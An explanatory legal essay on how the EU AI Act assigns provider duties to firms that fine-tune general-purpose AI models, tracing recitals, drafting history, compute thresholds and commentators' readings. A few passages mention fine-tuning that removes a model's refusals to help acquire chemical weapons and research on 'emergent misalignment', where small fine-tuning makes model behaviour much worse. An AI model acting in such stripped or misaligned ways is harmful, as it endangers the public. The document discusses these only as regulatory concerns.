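# How the EU AI Act's text treats those who fine-tune or modify general-purpose AI models

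## What the Act says about changing a general-purpose AI model

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha, in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*, describes it as essentially product safety law, because it treats AI systems like products, sorts them by risk, and sets stricter requirements for the riskier ones. The European Commission's first draft, from April 2021, had no rules for general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into many different products. Legislators added such rules after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The rules apply to the "provider" of a model, but no article settles when a company that changes someone else's model becomes its provider.

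Suppose a software firm in Ghent downloads a language model that a large developer has released for anyone to use. The firm fine-tunes the model, training it further on its own archive of commercial contracts until it drafts and checks contracts better than the original did, and sells the result across the EU under its own brand. Fine-tuning usually takes only a small fraction of the original model's training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Most of what the model can do still comes from the developer's training, which the firm never saw and may know little about. Does the firm owe regulators everything the developer owes them, only an account of its own work, or nothing?

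### Models, systems and providers

The Act regulates models separately from AI systems. A system is the product people use, such as a chatbot or a hiring tool, and a model is one component of it. Recital 97, a numbered paragraph in the Act's preamble, gives a user interface as an example of what a model needs to become a system. If the firm in Ghent offers the bare model for download, it supplies a model but not a system. If it builds the model into a contract-checking application, it also provides a system and becomes a "downstream provider", the Act's term for the provider of a system that integrates a model.

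Under recital 97, a provider that builds its own model into its own system and sells the system has also put the model on the market, so the rules on models still apply. The recital's only exception is for internal processes that are not essential to any product or service for outsiders and do not affect people's rights.

Whether the contract model is the firm's "own" depends on Article 3(3). In the text that the Council of the EU published in May 2024, a provider is a person or body that develops a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, for money or free of charge. The firm clearly trades under its own name, but it is less clear whether it has "developed" a model, because the definition sets no minimum amount of work.

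Article 3(9) defines "placing on the market" as the *first* making available of a model in the Union. If the contract model is legally still the developer's model, the developer has already placed it on the market and the firm cannot do so again. If it is a new model, the firm places it on the market with its first sale. Much therefore depends on when fine-tuning produces a new model. The Act defines "substantial modification" only for AI systems, and Article 25, which passes a provider's duties to whoever changes a product, likewise concerns high-risk systems.

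The modified model must also be a general-purpose model. Under Recital 98, a model should be considered significantly general if it has at least a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and was trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision. Further training on contracts would rarely remove that generality. A firm that narrowed a model until it could do little besides work on contracts could argue that the chapter on general-purpose models no longer covers the model.

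### Two tiers of duties

Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose AI model and contains four main duties:

- The provider must write technical documentation, keep it up to date, and give it to the authorities on request. Annex XI lists the minimum contents, among them the model's architecture, its training methods, the origin and selection of its data, the compute that went into it and its energy consumption.
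- It must give information to companies that want to build the model into their own systems, so that they understand its capabilities and limits and can meet their own duties.
- It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. In particular, it must identify and respect the opt-outs by which rightsholders reserve their works from text and data mining.
- It must publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content it used for training, on a template from the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI.

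Article 55 adds a second tier of obligations for providers of models with systemic risk. The Act presumes a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. These providers must evaluate the model, including by deliberately attacking it to find weaknesses. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against intruders.

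Open-source developers get a partial exemption. A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, and makes public its weights (the trained parameters), its architecture and information on its use, need not produce the technical documentation or the information for downstream providers. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk or, under Recital 103, to providers that charge for the model. In the example, the exemption may well cover the large developer, which gives its model away, but not the small firm, which sells its version.

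These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, a year before the Act's general date of application. The Commission supervises compliance, but its enforcement powers began only on 2 August 2026. *AI Regulation published in the EU official journal* (2024), from the German occupational safety body KAN, lists the chapter on general-purpose models among those that apply early, but not the chapter that gives the Commission its supervisory powers. Under Article 111(3), as recorded in EU Monitor's *Regulation 2024/1689* (2024), models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. If the contract model counts as new, a firm that first sells it in 2026 doesn't get this grace period, even if the original model dates from 2024.

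### The two recitals on modification

Two passages in the preamble are directly about changing a model. According to recital 97, general-purpose models "may be further modified or fine-tuned into new models". This means that fine-tuning can produce a new model, but not that it always does, and the recital contains no test for deciding when it does.

Under Recital 109, the duties of providers should be proportionate. People who develop or use models for non-professional or scientific research purposes need not comply, and small companies should have simpler ways of complying. When someone modifies or fine-tunes a model, providers' duties should be "limited to that modification or fine-tuning". A provider could, for example, take the technical documentation that already exists and add a description of its changes and of any new training data. This limits the duties a modifier can have but does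 not specify which modifiers have them.

If the firm in Ghent were a provider, its technical documentation would cover the fine-tuning run: its purpose and method, the number of contracts, where they came from and how the firm selected them, the compute and energy used, and the test results. The firm would not have to reconstruct how the developer trained the original model.

The recital's example, however, applies only if the firm has existing documentation to complement, and it may not. Article 53 requires the developer to give its technical documentation to the authorities, not to people who modify the model, and an open-source developer may never have written any. A firm that also builds a system can ask for the information meant for downstream providers, but the minimum list for that information leaves out compute and energy, and the open-source exemption also removes the duty to provide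 it. The Act does not explain what the firm should do when there is no earlier documentation.

The duty to provide **information for downstream providers** matters if the firm sells its model to other software companies that will build on it. Under a strict reading of the limit, the firm would have to explain only what it changed. That would not help customers much, because they need to understand the whole model, including weaknesses the firm inherited. The sensible course is to pass on whatever the developer published and add a description of the changes. If the firm sells only a finished application to law offices, nobody else integrates the model, so the firm has little to do under this duty.

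The limit is easier to apply to the **copyright policy**. The firm is responsible for the material it gathered. If it added legal commentary from the web to its archive, it would have to check those pages for opt-outs, but would not have to investigate the developer's earlier scraping. Being small does not reduce this duty, because the relief for small companies in recital 109 is "without prejudice to Union copyright law".

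The training summary would describe the contract archive and any other new sources. It need not list every document. Under recital 107, it should be generally comprehensive, for example by naming the main collections, and providers and authorities should take trade secrets into account.

The limit fits Article 55 much less well. A firm can document a fine-tuning run separately from the original training, but it cannot test the run separately, because any evaluation or simulated attack tests the whole model. It also can do little to secure weights that the developer has already released publicly. The text gives some reason to doubt that the limit was meant to cover models with systemic risk. Recital 109 refers to "the obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models", which is almost word for word the heading above Articles 53 and 54, while Article 55 stands under a separate heading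 for models with systemic risk. Recital 97 adds that these models "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". But a provider of such a model is also a provider of a general-purpose model, so recital 109 can be read broadly enough to cover both tiers. The documentation example does not help to choose between the two readings.

### How much weight a recital carries

All of this relief is in the Act's preamble. Recitals explain the articles of an EU law but do not themselves impose duties. The EU's highest court has firmly upheld this distinction in cases unrelated to AI.

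In *Criminal proceedings against Gunnar Nilsson, Per Olov Hagelgren and Solweig Arrborn* (1998), Swedish prosecutors charged three people over inseminating cows with semen from Belgian Blue bulls, a breed that Sweden regarded as carrying a genetic defect. An EU directive stopped member states from blocking such semen once another member state had accepted the bulls. The Swedish court asked the European Court of Justice whether the directive's preamble nevertheless allowed national exceptions. The Court of Justice ruled that it did not, because a preamble has no binding legal force and nobody can rely on it to depart from the actual provisions.

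The European Court of Justice applied the same rule in *Deutsches Milch-Kontor* (2005). A German company had received an export refund for cheese it sold to Yugoslavia, and the customs office wanted the money back because the cheese was meant for processing. One recital in the refund rules referred to cheese for direct consumption. The court held that a recital could not justify departing from the provisions, or reading them "in a manner clearly contrary to their wording", and that the company could still get the refund if the cheese fitted one of the listed product codes.

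The word "clearly" leaves room for a recital to help a court choose between readings when an article allows more than one. The practical effect of recital 109 therefore depends on whether it interprets Article 53 or removes part of what that article requires.

Article 53 requires providers to draw up documentation of the model, "including its training and testing process", and has no exception for providers that modified somebody else's model. The firm still has a fairly good case on documentation. Annex XI, which is binding, requires its items "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", and information on data "where applicable". A recital can properly guide the reading of such loose phrases.

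Recital 109's limit is harder to apply to the training summary. Article 53(1)(d) requires a summary of the content used to train the model, and the contract model was trained on the developer's data as well as the contracts. A firm that lists only its contracts must rely on recital 109 to leave out the developer's data. It could argue that the developer must publish a summary of that data anyway, open-source or not, so repeating it would add nothing. That seems reasonable and is probably what the legislators wanted, given that they wrote the limit down. But an authority or rightsholder that wanted the full summary could rely on the wording of the article, and the firm could cite only a recital in response.

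The same rule can work in a modifier's favour. Recital 97's mention of "new models" can only affect how Article 3(3)'s definition of a provider is interpreted, and cannot itself make anyone a provider. Anyone outside that definition has no obligations under Article 53, whatever the preamble suggests.

The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act but left this arrangement unchanged. The regulation has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). It did not change the definition of a provider in Article 3(3), Article 51, Article 53 or Annex XIII. Its changes to Article 3 concern safety components and company sizes, and those to Article 25 concern cooperation between companies in the supply chain of high-risk systems. The limit on a modifier's duties is still not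 in any article.

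## How the wording was negotiated, October 2023 to June 2024

Parliament, the Council and the Commission worked out the rules on general-purpose models in "trilogues", their closed negotiations over the text of an EU law. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, started from different proposals. Spain, which then held the Council's Presidency, compared the two for the member states' ambassadors on 28 November 2023, in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023).

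The Council's Article 4b covered general-purpose AI systems that might become part of high-risk systems, and let the Commission adjust the requirements later. Parliament's Article 28b covered "foundation models", its term for what the Act now calls general-purpose AI models. It put the requirements directly into the law and applied them to a model before anyone built it into a system. The Presidency thought both articles aimed to divide responsibility more fairly along the "value chain", the series of companies between a model's developer and the final user. The Presidency did not discuss companies like the firm in Ghent.

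### Compute as a stand-in for capability

The Presidency had already outlined a merger on 17 October, in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). (The Council's papers on the Act share this title, so readers can tell them apart only by date.) The outline consisted of "landing zones", outcomes that both sides might accept, but did not yet include draft articles.

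The Presidency's proposal reserved the strictest duties for "very capable" foundation models, whose abilities exceed the state of the art and may not yet be fully understood. No tools existed for predicting or measuring such abilities, so the Presidency proposed training compute as a proxy, with a threshold set at the amount it expected the best models of 2024 and 2025 to use. It conceded that the proxy was based on very recent research and on calculations for large language models alone.

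A model above the threshold would only be presumed to belong in the stricter class. Its provider would have to notify the new AI Office, but could argue in the same notification that the model was not very capable. In exceptional cases, the Office could also put a model below the threshold into the stricter class, for instance after a warning from scientists. This arrangement entered the Act with few changes.

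Another part of the Presidency's outline would have required outside testing before a very capable model went on the market "(or in case of retraining)". Testers vetted by the Office would attack the model to find weaknesses, and the provider would send the Office the results. The mention of retraining is the closest the Presidency came in 2023 to a special rule for changed models. It was probably meant for developers who retrain their own models, since the duty was for "providers of very capable foundation models", but the wording doesn't exclude a different company doing the retraining. The outline also didn't specify how much retraining would trigger the testing.

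The phrase is missing from the November draft. By January 2024, a recital provided for evaluations "in particular prior to its first placing on the market", along with risk management throughout the model's life. Retraining alone no longer triggered an evaluation. This made the text less clear for those who modify another company's model, because it was uncertain whether a modified model has its own first placing on the market.

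### From 10^26 to 10^25

The draft articles the Presidency attached to the November note presumed high-impact capabilities when the "amount of compute used for its training" exceeded 10^26 FLOP. A separate presumption, based on reach, covered any model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A provider could still argue that its model "exceptionally" posed no systemic risk.

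The November articles did not limit the duties of a company that modifies a model, and their definition of a downstream provider was only a placeholder. Fine-tuning appeared in the annex on technical documentation, under which providers were to describe adaptations of the model, "including alignment and finetuning", where applicable. The annex did not specify who counts as the provider after a model is modified.

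The last trilogue began on 6 December. The *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* of that date lowered the threshold to 10^25 FLOP and changed the measure to the "cumulative amount of compute used for its training". It also moved the reach criterion from the article to an annex. The duty to evaluate a model with standardised protocols, which in November had applied to every provider, now applied only to providers of models with systemic risk. This change would have considerably reduced the burden on a small firm that counted as a provider because it had fine-tuned a model.

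The proposal still had no separate provision for modifiers. It added the missing definition of a downstream provider, but that definition mentioned only integrating a model, not changing one. The drafters clearly knew that people would change models, because their open-source exemption depended on a licence that allowed "modification", but they didn't specify what duties would follow.

Neither draft explains the word "cumulative". The December proposal has recitals on systemic risk, copyright and the size of models, but none on how to count compute. Its annex of criteria for individual designations by the Commission lists "the amount of compute used for training the model", without "cumulative". If the drafters had considered the word very important, they would probably have used it in both places. But the annex also allows estimates based on cost, training time or energy use, so a rough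 figure would be enough there, and the mismatch may just be due to hurried drafting. The proposal marks its changes against a "Commission compromise proposal v2", so the word could also have come from an intermediate version.

The lower threshold is easier to explain. In its later account of the deal, the Presidency described 10^25 as higher than Parliament had initially wanted and lower than the 10^26 in the Council's mandate. The drafts contain no evidence that "cumulative" was part of the same bargain, although counting more compute and lowering the threshold both bring more models into the stricter tier.

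### The recitals of January 2024

The negotiators reached a political agreement on 8 December. Agence Europe, a Brussels news agency, reported that technical meetings would follow to finalise the text. The resulting text is in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), document 5662/24 of 26 January. According to its cover note, the technical work in January served "to align the text of the recitals with the text of the articles".

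This compromise text contains early versions of all three recitals that matter for modifiers, provisionally numbered 60a, 60g and 60n. Their wording may be slightly older than the document, because *AI-Act Draft Status 21 January 2024* (2024), from the Austrian law firm Schoenherr, reproduces a "final draft" dated five days earlier. The table takes the adopted wording from *Recital 111* on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk website, as well as *Recital 109* and the copy of recital 97 on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

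| Recital | January 2024 | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| 97 (then 60a) | Models "may be further modified or fine-tuned into new models" | Unchanged |
| 109 (then 60g) | "the obligations for providers should be limited to that modification or fine-tuning" | "the obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models should be limited", with the same ending |
| 111 (then 60n) | Training compute "cumulates the compute used across the activities and methods" that enhance the model | "The cumulative amount of computation used for training includes the computation used across" them |

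The differences look editorial. Lawyer-linguists, who check the legal language of EU legislation, could still revise the January text. Elsewhere in recital 111, "users" became "deployers" and "release on the market" became "placing on the market", both to match the Act's defined terms.

The edits are small, but they affect words on which lawyers might want to rely. The limit in recital 109 refers to "providers of general-purpose AI models", which may suggest that it does not cover models with systemic risk. In January, the text said only "providers". The longer phrase is therefore weak evidence that anyone deliberately excluded the stricter tier, although the recital's opening sentence already used that phrase in January.

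Recital 111 is a similar case. "Cumulates" suggests a complete sum over the listed activities, while "includes", which replaced it, can introduce an incomplete list. But "cumulates the compute" is unidiomatic, and a linguist would have wanted to replace it anyway, so it would be risky to conclude from "includes" that the legislators wanted to count some further kind of compute.

Recital 60n in effect explained "cumulative", which the December proposal had not done. The compute to be added up was that used in activities intended to improve the model before deployment, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". The recital did not address the case that matters to a fine-tuner, in which different companies carry out those activities. The designation annex, now Annex XIII, still did not include the word "cumulative".

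The cover note also states that the grace period for models already on the market would apply "irrespective of whether there is a substantial modification or not". The Presidency applied to models a term that the Act reserves for AI systems. It apparently thought that a model could change substantially and still be the same model, at least for the purposes of the grace period. This is in slight tension with recital 60a, in which fine-tuning can produce new models. The two are compatible if only some changes, or only changes by another company, make a model new, but the Presidency didn't address this in the note, and a cover note has no legal force.

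### France's objection and the final votes

After the deal, France still considered the threshold of 10^25 FLOP too low and the duty to publish information about copyrighted training material too broad. On 2 February 2024 the member states' ambassadors approved the text unanimously. Open Future's *Compromise text approved by the Member States* (2024) records that France backed down on both points, and the threshold did not change.

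Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement* reports that France and Germany had been among several governments arguing for looser rules on the most powerful systems, to protect their own leading companies. Germany announced its support for the deal on 30 January, three days before the vote. A source told the agency that the text had changed little at the last minute.

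France's objection was about which models would face the stricter duties. A higher compute threshold would have left more models in the lower tier, however the compute was counted. The reported dispute therefore doesn't help determine whose compute counts when a second company fine-tunes a model.

Parliament adopted the agreed text on 13 March 2024 as a single compromise amendment, and according to the Council of the EU, nobody tabled any other amendments. The Council adopted it on 21 May, and the two institutions signed the Act on 13 June, according to European Sources Online.

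### How the fine-tuning sentence got in

On the day the Act was signed, the journalist Luca Bertuzzi (2024) described the origin of recital 109's sentence on fine-tuning in *How the EU’s rules on AI models will ripple down*, a comment piece for the regulatory news service MLex. He reported that negotiators added the sentence in the final technical meetings, after the political agreement. Throughout the talks, he wrote, European companies had been assured that the chapter would apply only to model providers such as OpenAI, Mistral or Google DeepMind. Bertuzzi reads the sentence as covering anyone who alters a model, and he saw it as a late extension of the law's reach.

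The documents support the timing, since the sentence is absent from the November and December proposals but present in the January text, and the Presidency confirmed that officials worked on the recitals in between. They also fit Bertuzzi's report that policymakers admitted developing the rules on models hastily in the final weeks. The Presidency had no draft articles to show the ambassadors in mid-October, and it sent them its merged text on 28 November, ten days before the deal.

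The assurances are harder to check because Bertuzzi does not say who gave them or how they were worded. "Only model providers" would also have been an ambiguous promise. It is literally true of the adopted chapter, but it excludes fine-tuners only if fine-tuning doesn't make them providers.

Bertuzzi also quotes an unnamed EU official involved in the drafting, who spoke of "many 'Easter eggs' hidden in the text". In software, an Easter egg is a feature that a programmer has hidden on purpose, so the official could have meant that drafters knowingly planted surprises. The remark could equally be a wry comment on a long law that few people had read closely. Bertuzzi uses it to suggest that the Act might contain other unexpected burdens. The official does not mention fine-tuning in the quotation, so the remark should not be read as an admission about recital 109.

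The evidence on what the negotiators wanted the sentence to do is mixed. If the January meetings only aligned the recitals with the articles, the sentence should not have added any duties, only described how existing duties apply to a modifier who is a provider anyway. Yet no article dealt with modification, so there was little for the sentence to be aligned with. Its closing words also describe the added documentation "as a means to comply with the value chain obligations", which fits better with the policymakers' aim, as Bertuzzi reports it, of covering companies along the chain in proportion to their role and size. Negotiators with that aim could have meant the sentence both to impose duties on modifiers and to limit those duties.

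The surviving papers are too one-sided to show which of these accounts is correct. The three notes come from the Council, which marked them LIMITE to restrict their circulation but has since put them online. The December proposal has no named author or Council document number. None of these papers shows who proposed the fine-tuning sentence, or whether Parliament's negotiators understood it as the Council's did. The main account of the technical meetings is by one journalist, who relies partly on an anonymous source.

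Even a frank note from one of the drafters would have limited weight, because the ambassadors and members of Parliament who approved the Act voted on its text, and most were not present when officials added the sentence. The drafts are more useful for testing claims about what changed. They show, for example, that the negotiators had a reference to retraining in October but left it out of the articles, and that "cumulative" was in the December article before any recital explained it.

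## Does everyone who fine-tunes a model become its provider?

The drafting papers leave this question open, and commentators disagreed about it from the start. Bertuzzi took recital 109 to cover anyone who alters a model, with obligations in proportion to the change. A day before his article appeared, the law firm Freshfields published a blog post, *EU AI Act unpacked #7* (2024), that found no rule on the point and suggested that minor changes would not count. The firm in Ghent has to document its contract archive on Bertuzzi's reading, but may not have to do anything on Freshfields'.

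### Everyone who changes a model

Some academics agree with Bertuzzi. In *AI Act for the Working Programmer*, a guide for software developers, Hermanns, Lauber-Rönsberg and colleagues (2024) also conclude from recital 109 that whoever fine-tunes a model takes on the provider's obligations for the changes. They state this in one sentence, without arguing for it.

There is still a decent argument that everyone who fine-tunes a model becomes its provider. Article 3(3) sets no minimum amount of work for developing a model, so any cut-off has to come from the interpreter. A cut-off is also less necessary on this reading, because smaller changes carry smaller duties. A firm that trained on a few hundred contracts, for example, could describe them in a page or two. Legislators would have had little reason to limit modifiers' duties if modifiers had none, but the limit would still be useful if only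 some modifiers were providers.

Some duties don't shrink, however. Even a very small modifier would need a copyright policy, and one based outside the EU would generally have to appoint a representative inside it. Bertuzzi himself doubted that the AI Office could supervise so many companies. He expected it to concentrate on the large developers and look at companies further down the chain only when something went wrong, or perhaps to check samples of fine-tuned models. The difficulty of supervision is a good reason to dislike the rule, but it is weak evidence that the text means something else.

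### Article 25 and changes that matter

Freshfields drew on Article 25, which determines who is responsible for a high-risk AI system after another company has changed it. High-risk systems include certain safety components of regulated products and systems for purposes listed in the Act, such as recruitment. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on data quality, human oversight and accuracy.

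According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, another company becomes the provider of a high-risk system in any of three situations:

- **Rebranding:** it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. The companies may agree by contract to divide the obligations differently.
- **Substantial modification:** it substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk.
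- **Change of purpose:** it changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, such as a general chatbot, so that the system becomes high-risk.

A modification is substantial if the original conformity assessment did not foresee it and it affects the system's compliance or its intended purpose, so planned changes do not count. Under recital 128, in the copy published by the consultancy DATUREX, a system may keep learning after its release without becoming a new system if its provider determined the resulting changes in advance and assessed them.

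Once a new provider takes over, the first one stops being the provider of that system but must still cooperate by supplying the necessary information, technical access and other help. Since July 2026 the article has specified that this includes adequate technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The first provider can avoid these duties by clearly stating that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one.

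A company that supplies a component of a high-risk system has a separate duty to make a written agreement with the system's provider about the information, access and help it will give. Suppliers that release tools to the public under a free and open-source licence are exempt, but the exemption doesn't cover general-purpose AI models. Read literally, the Act requires the developer of an openly released model to make an agreement with every company that builds a high-risk system on it, including companies the developer doesn't know about.

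All of these rules are about high-risk systems. Freshfields acknowledges that Article 25 doesn't apply directly to models, but infers from it that a minor technical change to a model would not shift responsibility either. It suggests that a change could be judged by how much technical and organisational effort it took and whether it alters the specifications in the model's documentation.

Adjusting a finished hiring system differs in important ways from adjusting its underlying model. The analogy still has some appeal, because if a small adjustment to the system leaves its vendor responsible, it would be odd for the same adjustment to the model to create a new model provider.

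One difference is that a substantial modification is a change from what someone assessed earlier, and models do not go through a conformity assessment. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, raises the same problem for general-purpose systems, which usually have no assessed purpose to compare a change with. A model's documentation could serve as the baseline instead, as Freshfields' second criterion implies, but an open-source model may not have such documentation.

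The consequences also differ. Under Article 25, the new provider replaces the old one and takes responsibility for the whole system, whereas recital 109 makes the modifier responsible only for its own change and leaves the developer responsible for the original model. A high threshold makes more sense for a complete transfer of responsibility than for a duty to describe one's own training data.

Applied in full, the analogy would also cover too many companies. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, a law journal article from December 2025, extend the rebranding rule to models. In their example, a company that offers its staff a system built on GPT-4 under the name "PromptCompany-GPT" becomes a provider of the model, but could avoid this by calling it "UnicornGPT". That is hard to reconcile with Article 3(3), which requires a provider to develop a model or have one developed,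 because choosing a name does neither. The analogy can support the modest claim that trivial changes don't make someone a provider, but it can't show which changes do.

In Bertuzzi's article, Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, suggested a narrower reading, in which fine-tuning might significantly shift duties only if it gives the resulting application a high-risk purpose. This reading needs no analogy, because Article 25 already provides for a change of purpose, and it fits a law that is stricter where the risks are greater. It would also spare the great majority of fine-tuners. But Article 25 shifts responsibility for a system. Recital 109 is about the duties of *model* providers, and Scannell's reading leaves it with very little effect when someone other than the original provider modifies the model.

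### A model that screens job applicants

Suppose the firm in Ghent fine-tunes the same open model on a client's past hiring decisions and sells the result as a tool that ranks job applicants. Recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk purposes, so the tool would very probably count as high-risk. The Act makes an exception for narrow procedural tasks that involve no profiling, which might cover a tool that only put CVs into a standard format.

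The firm is therefore the provider of a high-risk system. It qualifies without Article 25 because it built the system itself from a bare model. If it had started from a finished chatbot, Article 25's rule on changes of purpose would have led to the same result. CERRE describes a company that licenses a general-purpose system and gets it to rank CVs using only a prepared prompt. That company is also the provider of a high-risk system, even though it trained nothing.

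It is less clear whether an employer becomes a provider when it merely gives its staff a general assistant. CERRE considers this uncertain if HR staff use the assistant to summarise CVs or compare candidates. Hacker and Holweg are stricter, and argue that running a few candidates through ChatGPT for an initial screening is enough to make the employer a provider, even if a person checks the result.

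The duties for the system are heavy. Hermanns and colleagues discuss a similar case, an imaginary tool called AutoRa that ranks university applicants. It repeatedly prompts a general-purpose model to judge whether one candidate is less suited than another, and its makers have fine-tuned the model on five years of the admissions board's decisions. The makers must examine the training data for biases that could lead to discrimination. They can do this for the board's decisions, but probably not for the original model's training data, which that model's developer may treat as a trade secret. Fine-tuning doesn't solve the problem, because it is hard to tell what a model has kept from its earlier training. The firm in Ghent would be in the same position, although the 2026 amendments delay these rules until at least late 2027.

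Commentators disagree on whether the firm is also the provider of a new *model*. Bertuzzi would say it is, as would Hermanns and colleagues, and the firm would then have to document the hiring data. Under Freshfields' criteria, it would probably not be one if the training run was small. Scannell considers the high-risk purpose decisive and already covered by the rules on systems.

In this example, whether the firm counts as a model provider makes a fairly small practical difference. The firm has to document its data for the high-risk system anyway, so the main additions would be a copyright policy and a public training summary. Provider status matters more for the contract model, because drafting and checking commercial contracts is not on the high-risk list. If the firm isn't a model provider, hardly anything in the Act requires it to record what it did.

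### Whether recital 109 makes anyone a provider

The disagreement is over one sentence in Recital 109, which limits providers' duties "in the case of a modification or fine-tuning" without specifying who does the modifying. The sentence could be read as applying only to modifiers who are already providers, or as making the modifier a provider.

Hacker and Holweg also consider a third possibility, that the sentence is only about original developers. They reject it for three reasons:

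- The developer often won't know that somebody else has fine-tuned its model. This is a good objection to making developers answer for strangers' changes. It doesn't touch the more natural version of the idea, in which a developer updates its own model and adds a few pages to documentation it already has.
- The sentence ends with a reference to "value chain obligations", which they take to mean Article 25. If only one company were involved, there would be no chain. But the duty in Article 53 to inform downstream providers is also an obligation along the value chain, so the phrase doesn't have to point to Article 25.
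- Somebody could fine-tune a very capable model on hate speech, and nobody would have to assess the result. The developer did not make the change, and a hateful chatbot is not a high-risk system. This is their best argument, but it only shows that the law should cover *some* modifiers.

Because a recital cannot impose duties, recital 109 can only limit the duties of someone who is already a provider. Bertuzzi's conclusion could still be correct, but it has to rest on the word "develops" in Article 3(3). A company that only writes prompts has probably not developed a model, while one that trains a new, smaller model to imitate a larger one, a technique called distillation, probably has. Fine-tuning falls between these cases, and the definition doesn't help much in deciding whether it counts as developing a model.

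The Commission reasoned in much the same way on its question-and-answer page. In the November 2024 version, reproduced by IEU Monitoring (2024), it concluded from recital 97's mention of new models that companies that fine-tune a model "may become providers of new models". It used recital 109 only for the limit on their duties. It wrote that when they become providers is "a difficult question with potentially large economic implications". The Commission kept this answer in the spring 2025 version of the page, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, and promised further clarification.

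This supports the view that the Act doesn't say when someone who modifies a model becomes its provider. Freshfields held that view alongside its analogy. After the Commission issued its guidelines, *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), from the law firm Orrick, still found that the Act does not address which modifications create a new model. This view is hard to fault as a description of the text.

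This is little help to a company that has to decide what to do. Freshfields recommended that companies specify their responsibilities in contracts, which can help a business that licenses a model from a developer willing to negotiate. But the firm in Ghent downloaded its model under a standard licence, and a contract wouldn't bind the AI Office on who counts as a provider.

### Should modifiers have duties?

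If the text allows several answers, the purpose of the rules matters more. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) examines whether regulation should apply to those who modify models at all. It discusses EU and UK policy rather than how to interpret the Act.

They argue for regulating modifiers because modifiers can undo a developer's safeguards. A developer might train its model to refuse to help people acquire chemical weapons, and someone else might then train the refusals away. A modifier can also raise the risk unintentionally, by improving an ability that has both harmful and legitimate uses. Rules that apply only to the original developer may miss both cases, since no developer can foresee every change.

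However, modifiers are numerous and range from individuals to large corporations. Many know too little about the underlying model to find or reduce its risks, and compliance costs burden small companies most. Modifiers also bring much of the benefit of these models, because the original developers lack the capacity and specialist knowledge to adapt them to every field.

Williams and colleagues would begin with voluntary guidance and requirements that developers reduce the risks of later modification, for instance by restricting which changes others can make. They would regulate modifiers directly only where modifiers could still raise risks to an unacceptable level. These modifiers could be an important group, because a developer that has published its model's weights has few ways to restrict changes.

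Their argument gives little support for imposing duties on everyone who fine-tunes a model. Preventing the harms they worry about requires testing and safeguards, but Article 53 mainly requires documentation and copyright compliance. A description of the contract archive in Ghent would not help prevent a chemical attack. It might help customers and rightsholders, which is a separate and more modest reason to require one.

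### The Commission's compute threshold

In a preliminary proposal in April 2025, the AI Office treated only some modifiers as providers. The proposal, the European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025), relied on the EU's general guide to product rules, under which a product may count as new after important changes. The Office would presume that a modifier was a provider if the modification took more than about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, a third of the level above which it would presume a text or image model to be general-purpose (10^22 FLOP). The threshold for modifiers was the same whatever the size of the original model.

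The July 2025 guidelines made the compute threshold relative to the original model. Orrick explains that a modifier becomes a provider only by significantly changing the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. An "indicative criterion" for such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, this threshold is a hundred times the April figure.

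The firm in Ghent is far below both thresholds. The Office approximates compute as six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), so fine-tuning an eight-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens takes about 5 × 10^18 FLOP.

### What compute misses

The main objection is that a small amount of training can change a model a great deal. Hacker and Holweg point to research on "emergent misalignment", in which minimal fine-tuning makes a model's behaviour much worse in unexpected ways. They would keep a compute threshold but add "consequence scanning", a structured review of what could go wrong. Either a large amount of compute or a major new risk would normally make the modifier a provider. (They describe the April draft as using a third of the original model's compute, which is really the July criterion.)

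Under their test, fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data would usually not count, while fine-tuning on hate speech would. Someone who uses custom instructions to create a chatbot that parses and evaluates CVs would probably become the provider of a high-risk system but not of a model. The test tracks risk more closely than compute does, but it gives less certainty, since two companies could scan the same change and get different results. It also covers some changes that involve no training, such as an instruction to produce hate speech, though it is hard to see how someone who writes an instruction has "developed" a model.

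The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, has proposed directly measuring how much a model's behaviour changes, which compute only approximates. But a small firm might then have to test both versions of a model to learn its own legal status. In April 2025 the Commission also still considered benchmarks too immature for deciding which models are general-purpose.

Orrick thinks the guidelines imply that the original provider is responsible for changes below the threshold, even though it didn't make them and modifiers have no duty to report them to it. The firm suggests that developers require reports and audit rights in their licences. Developers of open models can't easily do so, because restrictive terms may disqualify them from the open-source exemption. Orrick also notes that the guidelines don't specify whether a series of small modifications adds up towards the threshold.

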